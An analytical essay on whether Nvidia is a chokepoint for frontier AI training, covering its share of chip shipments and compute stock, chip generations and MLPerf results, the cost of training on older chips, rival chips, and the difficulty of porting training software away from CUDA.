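Nvidia's share of new shipments shows no clear trend. Voronoi's *Ranked* puts it at 65.5% for the last quarter of 2025, with 2.96 million H100-equivalents. The figure for April to June 2026 is 62.5%, and the three-point difference is well within the error. According to Hindustan Times, the share has been at least 58% in every quarter since the start of 2025.

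The stock of AI chips affects what developers can run today, while new shipments affect what they can add. A supplier's share of this stock can change faster than is normal for machines that stay in use for years, because the stock is growing so fast. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that it tripled in 2025, to about 20 million H100-equivalents, so two thirds of it was less than a year old.

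If the stock triples again within a year, to 60 million, and Nvidia supplies 62.5% of the new chips, its share of the stock will slip from 65% to about 63%. If Nvidia supplied only 30% of the new chips, its share would fall to 42%. A rival that could get enough chips made could therefore overtake Nvidia in less than a decade.

### What the revenue figures add

On 17 November 2026 Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the three months to 25 October, including $107.6 billion from data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). Data-centre revenue had more than doubled in a year, and nearly $20 billion of the total came from Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, in its first quarter of production shipments. Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026) reports that Nvidia expects revenue of about $130 billion in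 the following quarter, a forecast that includes no data-centre compute sales to China.

Nvidia's competitors are much smaller by revenue. Hindustan Times reports $16.7 billion for Broadcom's AI chips in the three months to August and $8.5 billion for AMD's data-centre business in the three months to September. Nvidia's $107.6 billion is 81% of the three companies' total. Nvidia's previous quarter ended in July, closer to the period of Epoch's estimates, and its data-centre revenue was $89 billion, according to Semafor's *Nvidia posts blowout quarter amid sustained chip demand* (2026). Using that figure, Nvidia's share is 78%.

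These percentages are rough. Nvidia's and Broadcom's figures include networking equipment, AMD's includes ordinary processors, and Amazon's and Huawei's chips are missing altogether.

Nvidia's share is higher by revenue than by computing power mainly because its chips cost more per unit of computing power. Epoch AI estimates that a B300 costs $43,000, or about $17,000 per H100-equivalent. Google pays Broadcom about $12,000 for a TPU v7, the newest Google chip in Epoch's price estimates. Epoch counts that chip as 2.3 H100s, so Google pays roughly $5,200 per H100-equivalent. Nvidia therefore brings in more than three times as much revenue as Broadcom for the same amount of computing power. Nvidia's high share of revenue is good evidence that it can charge high prices, but it overstates how much of the world's AI compute Nvidia supplies.

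AMD's data-centre revenue rose 97% in a year, slightly less than Nvidia's, while Broadcom's AI revenue more than tripled. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia's sales to the largest cloud and internet companies rose 71%, whereas its sales to all other data-centre customers rose 195%. The difference could mean that big companies with their own chips are starting to need Nvidia less, or that they are renting more capacity from smaller cloud companies, which buy the Nvidia chips in their place.

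### Who owns which chips

Dependence on Nvidia varies widely among owners of AI compute. Google is the largest owner, with about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, a quarter of the world's total. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that almost 4 million of these were TPUs, with an interval of 3.1 to 4.5 million. Excluding Google, Nvidia's share of the remaining stock is about 80%.

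Google still buys from Nvidia. Epoch AI cites a 2024 press report that Google had ordered 400,000 GB200 chips, worth around $15 billion. It also cites an analyst's claim that Google had to buy many Nvidia GPUs because it could not get enough TPUs. Google's cloud customers also want Nvidia chips, so even Google would lose something if Nvidia stopped deliveries.

Microsoft relies on Nvidia for nearly all of its AI compute, with a small amount from AMD. Epoch AI estimates that Microsoft provided about 21% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025. Microsoft also has its own chip, Maia, but has said little about how many it uses.

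Amazon's 1.4 million Trainium2 chips provide somewhat over 900,000 H100-equivalents of compute, but Nvidia still supplied the larger share of Amazon's compute up to the end of 2025.

Meta is harder to classify because Nvidia is its main supplier but not its only significant one. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue rose from 11% to about 13% in 2025, and that Meta and Microsoft together bought most of AMD's AI GPUs. Meta has also deployed "hundreds of thousands" of its own chips, according to Epoch AI, but most are probably early versions with a small fraction of an H100's power. It also rents capacity from Google, Oracle and CoreWeave.

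Chinese companies together owned just over 5% of the world's compute, without counting smuggled chips or capacity that they rent abroad.

The company that owns a chip is often not the one that uses it. Amazon built up Trainium largely for Anthropic, which had about 500,000 H100-equivalents of Trainium2 at a single campus in Indiana at the end of 2025. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, xAI's cluster of Nvidia GPUs, which Epoch AI estimates at about 300,000 H100-equivalents. Anthropic already had good access to two kinds of custom chip, but it presumably rented the Nvidia GPUs because it was short of compute and they were available.

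### Why none of this measures training

Most AI compute is neither owned nor used by the leading laboratories. Epoch AI's median estimates for the end of 2025 are 1.74 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1 million for Meta's frontier laboratory and 0.62 million for xAI, now part of SpaceX. The total is 6.1 million. The intervals are wide, especially for Google DeepMind, whose estimate ranges from 1 to 2.5 million.

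The five laboratories' share of the world's operating compute depends on how many of the chips sold were already running. Epoch AI estimates that 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold were in operation if installation takes three months, and about 12 million if it takes six. The laboratories would have used 38% of the operating compute in the first case and 51% in the second. Epoch thinks they probably used less than half.

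The rest has many other uses. Google says about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which includes serving Gemini to companies and renting chips to outsiders. Outside estimates from mid-2025 suggest that Meta uses about half of its own for recommender systems, which choose the posts and advertisements people see. Smaller developers and companies that run open-weight models also use some of the rest. None of these chips is used to train a frontier model, but they all count towards Nvidia's 62.5% or its rivals' share.

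Even the laboratories use most of their compute for work other than final training runs. OpenAI used half of its compute for inference and, if the 2024 pattern held, most of the rest for experiments. If all five laboratories split theirs the same way, final runs used less than a quarter of their combined compute. That is under a tenth of the compute operating worldwide, assuming installation takes three months. The true figure could be somewhat higher or lower, because only OpenAI's split is known, and only roughly.

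The estimates of each laboratory's compute also do not show whose chips it used. OpenAI disclosed only the electrical power of its data centres, and Epoch AI converted this into H100-equivalents using the specifications of Nvidia's GPUs. The result cannot be evidence that OpenAI depends on Nvidia, because Epoch assumed Nvidia chips to calculate it.

Non-Nvidia chips made up about 35% of the world's stock of AI compute at the end of 2025, several times what the final training runs needed. Based on quantity alone, the five laboratories could have trained all their models either without Nvidia chips or entirely on them, and Nvidia's share of the world's compute would have been the same. But Google held more than half of the non-Nvidia compute, so the other four could have used that part only if Google had been willing to rent it to them.

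## What a new chip generation adds and what it costs to be a generation behind

The second premise of the chokepoint claim is that a lab without Nvidia's newest chips falls too far behind to compete. In recent training benchmarks, the gap between one generation and the next is near the low end of the early estimates, which ranged from 2.3 to 33 times.

### From the A100 to Rubin

The table shows Nvidia's main training chips since 2020. Speeds are Nvidia's rated peaks in trillions of FLOP per second. The Rubin figures come from Nvidia's product page, and the older chips' power and price figures come from Epoch AI.

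| Chip | First shipped | 16-bit speed | 8-bit speed | 4-bit speed | HBM | HBM bandwidth (terabytes per second) | Scale-up domain | Power | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020 | 312 | 624 (integers only) | – | 80 GB | 2 | 8 chips | 400 W | $12,000 |
| H100 | 2022 | 989 | 1,979 | – | 80 GB | 3.35 | 8 chips | 700 W | $25,000 |
| B200 / GB200 | Late 2024 | 2,250 / 2,500 | 4,500 / 5,000 | 9,000 / 10,000 | About 186 GB | 8 | 8 / 72 chips | 1,200 W | $37,000 |
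| B300 / GB300 | 2025 | About 2,500 | About 5,000 | About 15,000 | 288 GB | 8 | 8 / 72 chips | 1,400 W | $43,000 |
| Rubin | 2026 | 4,000 | 17,500 | 35,000 | 288 GB | 19.2 | 72 chips | 2,500 W with the whole site | Not public |

The GB200 and GB300 are versions of the B200 and B300 that Nvidia sells with its own CPUs, usually in racks of 72. Rubin's power figure is not comparable with the others because it includes CPUs, networking and cooling. Nvidia gives no wattage for the chip itself on its page, but says a 100-megawatt data centre can hold 40,000 of them, which works out at 2,500 watts each.

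Specifications of unreleased chips also change. Lockwood, who keeps technical notes on supercomputer hardware, recorded a memory bandwidth of 13 terabytes per second for Rubin. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES* reported 22 at the launch in January 2026, and Nvidia's page now lists 19.2. These changes are a reason for caution about the rest of the roadmap Nvidia presented in March 2025, which has Rubin Ultra in 2027 and the Feynman generation in 2028.

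### Where the gains come from

Much of the rated improvement comes from smaller number formats. A 16-bit number can take 65,536 values and a 4-bit number only 16, so the circuits that multiply 4-bit numbers are much smaller and more of them fit on a chip. 4-bit numbers also take up less memory and travel faster between chips. The A100 had no 8-bit format suited to training. Hopper added one, and Blackwell added a 4-bit format in which small blocks of numbers share a scaling factor that adjusts the 16 values to each block's range.

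Comparing chips that use different number formats can exaggerate the speedup from a new generation. Rubin's 4-bit speed is 112 times the A100's 16-bit speed, but Rubin is only 13 times as fast when both chips use 16-bit numbers.

Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia claimed at launch that Rubin was five times as fast as the GB200 for inference and 3.5 times as fast for training, both in 4-bit arithmetic. The inference claim compares a rating of 50,000 for Rubin with 10,000 for the GB200. Nvidia's page labels Rubin's rating a sparse specification, which means it includes multiplications the chip skips because one of the numbers is zero, while the GB200's rating excludes them. The GB200 is rated at 20,000 with sparsity, so the like-for-like gain is 2.5 times. The training claim is a fair comparison with the GB200, but Rubin's gain over its direct predecessor, the B300, is 2.3 times. In 16-bit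 arithmetic, Rubin is only 1.6 times as fast as either chip.

The number format has also affected estimates of how many chips an export rule allows. An American rule of January 2025 capped chip exports to most countries, letting each import the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s through 2027. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, converted this cap into 21,988 B200s or 13,193 GB300s. That makes one GB300 worth 3.8 H100s, whereas Epoch AI counts it as 2.5. The rule scores a chip by multiplying its speed by the number of bits in the format. The GB300 scores 60,000 with its 4-bit speed (15,000 × 4) but only 40,000 with its 8-bit speed (5,000 × 8), and the paper's conversion fits the higher score. A country that trained in 8-bit arithmetic would get a third less computing power from its 13,193 chips than the conversion implies.

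Nvidia also puts more silicon in each package. Lithography machines can print only a limited area at once, and the H100 nearly fills it. For Blackwell, Nvidia therefore joined two pieces of silicon into one chip. Each half of a GB200 does 1,250 trillion 16-bit operations per second, only 26% more than a whole H100. Hopper and Blackwell use closely related TSMC manufacturing processes, so Blackwell could gain little from smaller transistors. Rubin uses a newer process, as Hopper did when it replaced the A100.

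From the A100 to the GB200, 16-bit speed rose eightfold, but power use tripled, since more silicon needs more electricity. A laboratory with a fixed supply of electricity would therefore get about 2.7 times as much computing from the upgrade.

The B300 shows why rated speed is an incomplete guide to training speed. It costs 16% more than the GB200 and is no faster in 16-bit or 8-bit arithmetic, but it has 50% more memory and faster 4-bit arithmetic. Nvidia's *MLPerf Benchmarks* reports that GB300 systems trained models up to 1.6 times as fast as the same number of GB200s.

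### The 72-GPU rack

Until Blackwell, Nvidia's fastest links between GPUs normally joined only the eight in a single server. In the newer racks, switches connect 72 GPUs so that each can reach any other at full speed. Microsoft, which rents out GB300 racks, lists a total of 130 terabytes per second for the links inside a rack and 800 gigabits per second for each GPU's connection to other racks. For each GPU, that is about 900 gigabytes per second in each direction within the rack and 100 gigabytes per second to other racks.

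That is a nine-to-one ratio, as in the H100 cluster described earlier, but the fast network now connects each chip to 71 others instead of seven.

Putting more GPUs in one rack can speed up the training of a mixture-of-experts model. Suppose a developer spreads a model's experts evenly over 64 GPUs, and each token may need any of them. If the GPUs sit in servers of eight, seven eighths of the traffic has to leave the server and travel at a ninth of the speed it would have in a single rack. Exchanging the data then takes 7/8 × 9, or about 7.9 times as long. If the exchange took up 10% of each training step in the rack, each step would take 69% longer in the servers.

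Developers can avoid some of this delay. Software can send data for one batch of tokens while the chips compute another, as Nvidia describes doing in its benchmark runs. When DeepSeek trained V3 on Hopper chips, it limited how many servers each token could be sent to. A large scale-up domain reduces the need for these workarounds and gives researchers more freedom in designing the model.

The other advantage of a new generation is more memory. Training commonly takes about 16 bytes per parameter, which store the parameter, its latest correction and the running averages the software keeps. DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, would therefore need 10.7 terabytes. A Rubin rack has 20.7 terabytes of HBM, enough to hold it all, while a server of eight H100s has 0.64 terabytes.

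### What training benchmarks measure

The best public comparison of training hardware is MLPerf Training, a set of tests from the industry consortium MLCommons. Each test measures how long a system takes to train a given model to a given quality. Using 4-bit arithmetic therefore improves a chip's result only if the model still reaches that quality, which makes the results much more informative than rated speeds.

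Rubin first took part in version 6.1, published in November 2026. Nvidia (2026) reports how much faster it was than the GB300 with the same number of chips:

| Task | Rubin's gain over the GB300 |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, 671 billion parameters, mixture-of-experts | 2.0 |
| gpt-oss, 20 billion parameters, mixture-of-experts | 1.6 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 1.6 |
| Fine-tuning Llama 2, 70 billion parameters | 1.5 |
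| FLUX.1, an image generator | 1.5 |
| DLRMv4, a recommender system | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning on Qwen3.5, 397 billion parameters | 1.4 |

All seven gains are smaller than the 2.3-fold increase in rated 4-bit speed, and far smaller than the 3.5-fold increase in rated 8-bit speed. Similarly, the H100 trained 2.3 times as fast as the A100 in MosaicML's test, although its rated 16-bit speed was 3.2 times as high. Mixture-of-experts models do not always gain much. For example, the small gpt-oss model gained no more than Llama 3.1.

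Nvidia claims on its product page that Rubin can train mixture-of-experts models with a quarter of the GPUs that a GB200 system needs. This is a projection for a model with 10 trillion parameters, trained on 100 trillion tokens in a month. The nearest measurement comes from CoreWeave, which trained DeepSeek-V3 2.7 times as fast on 256 Rubins as on 256 GB200s. With 72 of each, it trained Llama 3.1 at 1.9 times the speed. CoreWeave calculated these ratios itself, and MLCommons has not verified them. A much larger model might gain more, but nobody has published a test of one.

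The DeepSeek-V3 test is the most useful one for judging frontier training because it uses the largest model and several companies submitted results. The next table combines figures from Nvidia, CoreWeave and Google with figures from two press reports, Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1* and ITHome's *谷歌第七代自研 Ironwood TPU 交卷*. Ironwood is Google's seventh-generation TPU. The last column multiplies the number of chips by the training time.

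| Chips | Minutes | Source | Chip-minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 GB300 | 31.96 | Google | 8,200 |
| 256 Rubin | 17.65 | CoreWeave | 4,500 |
| 256 Rubin | 16.12 | Hardwareluxx | 4,100 |
| 1,024 GB300 | 8.03 | Nvidia | 8,200 |
| 1,024 Rubin | 4.14 | Nvidia | 4,200 |
| 2,048 Ironwood | 5.03 | ITHome | 10,300 |
| 8,192 Ironwood | 1.70 | Google | 13,900 |
| 8,192 GB300 | 1.53 | Hardwareluxx | 12,500 |
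| 10,240 GB300 | 1.38 | Nvidia | 14,100 |

A laboratory would need about 2,000 GB300s to match 1,024 Rubins, if the GB300s keep scaling as well as they did up to 1,024 chips. At 8,192 chips, the GB300s needed about 50% more chip time for the same job than in smaller clusters, so replacing one fast chip with two slow ones gets less efficient as clusters grow. The benchmark exaggerates this problem because it divides a job of a few minutes among thousands of chips, whereas a real frontier run lasts months and gives each chip more to do between data exchanges.

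Software improvements also raised Nvidia's results by 20% to 85% on unchanged hardware, depending on the task, and AMD's by about 20%, according to Hardwareluxx. Rubin's own gain over the GB300 was 40% to 100%. Owners of old chips can therefore get some of the progress that people attribute to new ones, as long as the manufacturer or somebody else keeps improving the software for the old chips.

### One training run on several generations

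Suppose a developer wants to complete a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, using 16-bit arithmetic at 40% utilisation. That is five times the 10²⁶ FLOP that the export rule set as the frontier, according to CSIS.

One hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so at 40% utilisation the chips need a combined peak speed of 1.45 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second. Dividing that by each chip's 16-bit rating gives the number of chips needed.

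| Chip | Number needed | Power of the chips | Purchase price |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 464,000 | 185 MW | $5.6 billion |
| H100 | 146,000 | 102 MW | $3.7 billion |
| B200 | 64,000 | 77 MW | $2.4 billion |
| GB200 | 58,000 | 69 MW | $2.1 billion |
| Rubin | 36,000 | 90 MW for the whole site | Unknown |

Using H100s instead of B200s requires 2.3 times as many chips and about a third more power, and costs about 54% more. The cost rises less than the number of chips because each H100 is cheaper. Since the developer can use the chips for other work before and after the run, only part of their price should count as a cost of the run. If the chips last four years, that share is about 7%, or $250 million for the H100s and $160 million for the B200s.

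The prices are Epoch AI's estimates for new chips. They exclude servers, networking and buildings, which would also cost more with a larger number of chips. Assuming equal utilisation generally favours the older chips, although it may understate the A100's performance relative to the H100. If the H100 is actually 2.3 times as fast as the A100, as MosaicML found, 336,000 A100s would be enough.

Smaller number formats widen the gap between generations. In 8-bit arithmetic, at the same utilisation, the run would take about 73,000 H100s, 29,000 GB200s or 8,300 Rubins. The A100s would have to stay at 16 bits. The Rubin figure is surely too low, because Rubin's measured gains are far below its 8-bit rating.

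Whether Rubin makes the run cheaper depends on its price. It trained between 1.4 and 2 times as fast as the GB300, which is listed at $43,000 in Epoch's table. Rubin would therefore lower chip costs on every task only if it sold for less than about $60,000, and on no task if it sold for more than $86,000. Even above $86,000, a developer short of electricity or space might want it.

### Why older chips might not be enough

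The argument for the second premise runs as follows:

1. The compute that goes into frontier training runs grows faster than any single chip improves.
2. Developers make up the difference mainly with more chips, and money, electricity and networks limit how many they can combine.
3. A laboratory without the new generation needs still more chips for the same run, and so reaches those limits sooner.
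4. It therefore falls behind, and further behind with each generation it misses.

Frontier training compute has grown 4.2-fold a year since 2018, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a study of the largest known clusters, found that performance per chip grew 1.6-fold a year and that buying more chips added another factor of 1.6. Together these account for growth of about 2.5-fold a year. The remaining factor of 1.7 has to come from other sources, such as longer runs or smaller number formats, and neither of these can continue indefinitely. If training compute grows more slowly in future, missing a chip generation will set a laboratory back by more time, because the same performance gap will equal a longer period of growth.

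Limits also exist, as the second step assumes. The supercomputer study found that each year the hardware cost of leading clusters grew 1.9-fold and their power needs doubled. But the argument only works if missing one generation is enough to push a laboratory over a limit, and most of the evidence suggests it isn't.

At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, 100 days of electricity would cost $36 million for the 464,000 A100s in the example and $15 million for the B200s. A company that spends billions on chips can afford the difference, but it may have more trouble finding a site with another 100 megawatts. CSET's *AI Chips*, an early study, argued that the energy costs of older chips "quickly balloon to unaffordable levels", and CSET's *Why AI Chips Matter* put the advantage of the most modern manufacturing at ten times or more. Those comparisons involve much older manufacturing processes than the ones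 used for the A100 and H100.

*Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China*, from the Washington think tank Institute for Progress, estimates that matching a top American cluster with Hopper chips costs roughly 50% more for training, close to the 54% in the example above. *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China* (Adamson, Khan and colleagues, 2025), also from the institute, puts the premium for the B30A, a cut-down Blackwell chip, at about 20% over an equivalent B300 cluster. Both reports oppose the sales they discuss, so their authors had a reason to stress how useful the chips would be, but the arithmetic is easy to repeat with Epoch AI's prices.

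The number of chips needed is no obstacle for a laboratory one generation behind. OpenAI used more than 100,000 GPUs for GPT-6 Astra, not far from the 146,000 H100s such a laboratory would need. But networking and breakdowns make very large clusters harder to run. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days when it trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, or about one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a run on 146,000 H100s would stop every 21 minutes, and one on 464,000 A100s would stop every six or seven minutes. Developers save the state of a run frequently to limit lost work, but if interruptions are frequent enough, restarting takes up much of the day.

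Training on older chips also depends on whether enough of them exist. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates add up to about 4.3 million H100s and H200s sold outside China by late 2025, so the 146,000 needed for the example run are a small part of the total. The same table lists only about 900,000 A100s from the start of 2022 until sales ended in 2023. The example run would need half of them, and they are scattered among hundreds of owners. Nvidia stops making old chips, and its quarterly sales of H100s and H200s fell from about 790,000 in the summer of 2024 to 127,000 a year later. CNAS (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, adds that older chips are also scarce while demand exceeds production. Pooling older chips can make up for one missed generation, but after two or three there may be none left to pool.

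Laboratories keep using older chips after a new generation arrives. According to the Institute for Progress, chips have stayed in use for training frontier models for roughly four years. In December 2025, a year after Blackwell began shipping, Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that most of the world's largest clusters still relied on the H100 and H200. OpenAI used both Hopper and Blackwell chips for GPT-5.2.

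### How far behind a generation is

A shortage of compute can be expressed as a delay. If a laboratory has 1/*r* of the leader's compute, and frontier training compute grows by a factor *g* each year, the laboratory can do the leader's current run after

delay in years = ln *r* ÷ ln *g*

With *g* at 4.2, a laboratory that spends as much as the leader but pays 50% more for its compute is about three and a half months behind. A laboratory with as many chips as the leader, but H100s instead of B200s, has an *r* of 2.3 and is seven months behind. A laboratory that kept adding chips as fast as the leader but missed four years of improvement would have an *r* of 1.6⁴, or 6.6, and be about 16 months behind, assuming it could still get the old chips.

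These delays are shorter than the phrase "a generation behind" suggests. CSIS says the export rule aimed to keep many countries at least a generation behind the frontier, but it means a generation of models, which is a tenfold increase in training compute, or about 19 months at the same rate of growth. Under the rule's cap of 50,000 H100s, a country could have completed the example run in 293 days. CSIS argues that the cap would have tightened as chips improved, because it would have allowed fewer of them. But those fewer chips would have done the same amount of work, and the cap would have tightened because everybody else's compute was growing. In May 2025 the American government announced that it would withdraw the rule.

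Better training methods can shorten the delay because they produce a given capability with less compute. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of such improvements, and its reasoning also applies to better chips. The access effect lets more developers afford a given level of performance, while the performance effect gives every developer more performance for the same money. In the paper's example, a large investor reaches a capability first. A developer with a moderate budget reaches it later, when efficiency has improved further, but by then the large investor has reached more advanced capabilities.

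Missing a chip generation may hardly matter to a developer that wants last year's capability. It matters a great deal to one that has to match the leader today, which is the case the second premise is about. Algorithmic progress helps that developer only if it finds better algorithms than the leader or learns of them sooner, because the leader keeps its compute advantage when both use the same methods.

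Reinforcement learning is harder to judge. It tolerates slower links, and Rubin's speedup over the GB300 was only 1.4x on the reinforcement-learning test, compared with 2.0x for pretraining DeepSeek-V3. Adding chips also helped less on this test. CoreWeave finished in 22.78 minutes with 256 GB200s. Nvidia used 1,024 of the newer Rubins, four times as many chips, and finished in 10.44 minutes, less than half the time.

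But old chips can be much worse at generating the answers, which is a form of inference. Nvidia advertised Blackwell as 30 times as fast as the H200 for inference. Institute for Progress points out that this figure leaves out prices and compares the best case for Blackwell with the worst case for Hopper. It estimates that inference on Hopper costs between one and five times as much as on Blackwell, depending on the workload. At five times the cost, a laboratory using Hopper with the leader's budget would be more than 13 months behind on that part of the work. The shift towards reinforcement learning could therefore make old chips more or less competitive, depending on how long the answers are and how many users or training tasks share a chip.

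### Rivals on the same schedule

The comparisons so far are all between Nvidia chips. If competitors' chips improve just as fast, a laboratory that needs the newest hardware doesn't depend on Nvidia specifically, because it can get new chips from any company that will sell them. This is the most important objection to the second premise, and the evidence mostly supports it for Google's chips.

At the end of 2022, the best TPU in Epoch AI's sales table counted as about a fifth of an H100 in peak 8-bit speed. Three years later, Google's Ironwood counted as 2.3 H100s and Nvidia's B300 as 2.5. Nvidia's best chip had gone from about five times as fast as Google's to less than 10% faster. The gap was also small in MLPerf's training results, where 8,192 Ironwoods took 11% longer than 8,192 GB300s to train DeepSeek-V3. Google could close that gap with a somewhat larger cluster, since it pays so much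 less per chip.

Rubin has widened the gap again. On the same model, 2,048 Ironwoods needed about 2.4 times as much chip time as 1,024 Rubins. Part of that difference is due to age, since the company with the most recent release usually looks a generation ahead, and Ironwood started shipping in 2025, about a year before Rubin.

AMD is further behind in training. In 2025 its MI325X matched Nvidia's H200 on a fine-tuning test, and IEEE Spectrum's *Nvidia's Blackwell Conquers Largest LLM Training Benchmark* concluded from this that AMD was one generation behind. In the latest round its MI355X beat the H200 on a similar test with eight chips but lost to the GB300. AMD's largest entry used 128 chips, and AMD submitted nothing for the DeepSeek-V3 test. No public result shows that AMD's chips would do well in a large pretraining run, but companies choose which tests to enter, so the lack of one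 doesn't prove that the chips would do badly.

Some sources of generational gains are easier for rivals to copy than others. TSMC sells its newer manufacturing processes to Google and AMD too, and the memory makers sell them faster HBM. Any chip designer can use smaller number formats. Nvidia's links and switches are proprietary, but Google's result with 8,192 chips shows that another company can build a network good enough for a large mixture-of-experts model. A laboratory with access to TPUs could therefore miss an Nvidia generation and still get comparable gains from Google's chips, while a laboratory whose software runs only on Nvidia's chips could not.

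## Why moving training off Nvidia chips is slow

A laboratory that wants to leave Nvidia has to move its software as well as buy other chips. Researchers at frontier laboratories write most of their code in frameworks that work with several makes of chip. Their dependence on Nvidia is mostly in lower-level code, a comparatively small amount that determines how fast everything else runs. Koh (2026), in *Why is Nvidia king of the AI chip hill*, therefore exaggerates the dependence of these laboratories when he writes that a firm building AI products on CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, has its "entire codebase" tied to Nvidia.

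### From model code to chip instructions

Researchers write models in PyTorch or JAX, two Python libraries. Their code can specify that two matrices should be multiplied without specifying how, and the library picks a routine for whatever chip is present. Nearly all of this code carries over to other chips. Amazon says PyTorch runs on Trainium "without modification", according to Hindustan Times, and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude Mythos Preview cut AMD MI355X onboarding* reports that TPUs can now run PyTorch models natively. But the code may run slowly on the new chip, and some models call CUDA routines directly, which developers must replace first.

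A compiler turns the model's operations into instructions for one kind of chip, merging some operations so that the chip accesses memory less often. Google's XLA compiles JAX programs for TPUs and also for Nvidia and AMD GPUs. Amazon's Neuron, a compiler with its own libraries, compiles models for Trainium. PyTorch's compiler mostly generates GPU code in Triton, a language from OpenAI that works on both Nvidia and AMD chips. Developers can keep the model's program when they change compilers, but the choices that made it fast on the old chip may not suit the new one.

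Compilers are often not good enough for the most heavily used operations, so engineers write kernels, the small programs that run on the chip, by hand. Nvidia's customers can use CUDA kernels that have been tuned over nearly two decades. AMD's equivalent platform, ROCm, includes HIP, a language that closely resembles CUDA, and HIPIFY, a tool that translates supported CUDA code into HIP. AMD warns that the two platforms' tools "are not directly interchangeable". A translated kernel may run correctly but slowly, because it keeps design choices that suited Nvidia's hardware.

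The last layer consists of the libraries that pass data between chips. Nvidia's library is NCCL, and AMD maintains a modified copy of it. Shan, Nishball and Xie (2026) write in *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?* that they asked Nvidia in 2025 whether it would help AMD adapt that copy to a planned redesign, and that Nvidia said no. But a year later, Nvidia accepted AMD's code into NIXL, a newer library for moving data between the machines that serve a model. AMD is also building its own communication library, MoRI, but five or six engineers are responsible for its whole development plan.

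| Layer | Nvidia | AMD | Google TPU | Amazon Trainium | What carries over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model code | PyTorch, JAX | PyTorch, JAX | JAX, PyTorch | PyTorch, JAX | Nearly everything |
| Compiler | PyTorch's compiler with Triton; XLA | The same | XLA | Neuron | The program, but not its tuning |
| Hand-written kernels | CUDA, Triton | HIP, Triton | Pallas | NKI | Triton code, and CUDA code after translation, to AMD only; both need new tuning |
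| Communication | NCCL | Modified NCCL, MoRI | Part of XLA | Neuron's library | The kinds of exchange, but not the code |

### Porting an attention kernel

Attention is the operation that relates each token of a text to the others. For every token the model computes three lists of D numbers, a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v*, and combines them as follows:

score(i, j) = qᵢ · kⱼ ÷ √D

weight(i, j) = exp(score(i, j)) ÷ the sum of exp(score(i, m)) over all tokens m

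output(i) = the sum of weight(i, j) × vⱼ over all tokens j

Attention can be written in a few lines of PyTorch, which run on any supported chip. Executed as written, those lines store a score for every pair of tokens in memory. A text of 8,192 tokens has 67 million scores, or 134 megabytes at two bytes each, and a model repeats the operation many times in every layer. A fast kernel avoids storing the full table by loading one block of keys and values at a time into the small memory next to the processor's cores and updating running totals.

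The engineer first has to rewrite the kernel for the new chip's instructions. Nvidia's chips run threads in groups of 32, whereas AMD's data-centre GPUs up to the MI355X used groups of 64, so the engineer has to divide each block differently. AMD's newest chip, the MI455X, also uses groups of 32, but Shan and colleagues point out that its instruction set is completely different from the MI355X's, while the instruction set of Nvidia's Rubin is very similar to Blackwell's. A laboratory that had ported its kernels to the MI355X would have to redo much of the work for the MI455X. In July 2026 PyTorch's code for the MI455X still labelled attention a "Tech Preview" and lacked some of the most valuable 8-bit routines.

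Engineers then have to tune the block size for the chip. With D at 128 and two bytes per number, a block of 128 keys and their values fills 64 kilobytes. The MI455X has 320 kilobytes of working memory beside each group of cores, so it can hold several blocks and load new ones while it computes. A chip with only 64 kilobytes would have to wait for each load. The best block size also depends on the memory's speed and the length of the text, and engineers usually find it by timing many variants on the actual chip.

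Checking the result is difficult. Rounding differs between chips, so a test has to allow small differences. *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) explains how tests miss errors. KernelBench, a standard set of kernel-writing tasks, checks each kernel on five random inputs of one fixed size. Suppose an attention kernel works in blocks of 128 and receives 1,000 tokens. It needs eight blocks, which hold 1,024, and must give the 24 empty places a score of minus infinity so that their weight is zero. If the programmer fills them with 0 instead, each counts as a real token, because exp(0) is 1. When the real scores are also near zero, the empty places take about 2.3% of the weight. A test with exactly 1,024 tokens would miss this error because it has no empty places.

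The researchers built 24 kernels, planted errors of this sort in nine, and tested all 24 on varied inputs against a 64-bit reference. The tests caught all nine faulty kernels and passed the other fifteen. So good tests can find these errors, at least in single kernels on a single GPU.

Some faults become noticeable only when thousands of chips work together. If a timing error corrupts one result in every 10,000 chip-hours, it will occur about once every 52 days on an eight-chip test server, but about ten times an hour in a run on 100,000 chips. Large clusters also strain the network in ways small ones do not. Shan and colleagues describe how a few very large data flows can crowd onto the same links while the rest of the network sits idle.

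No laboratory has published a full account of debugging a frontier training run on newly adopted chips, but AMD's experience with inference suggests what can go wrong. Shan and colleagues report that DeepSeek's R1 model scored over 95% on school mathematics problems when AMD machines split the work one way, and near zero when engineers added another standard optimisation. AMD has fixed that fault. In another case, a kernel read memory it had never cleared, and the model wrote fluent text with wrong answers. AMD patched this in June 2026, but with 64 requests at a time the model still scored about 80% instead of 94%.

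### Why inference is easier to move

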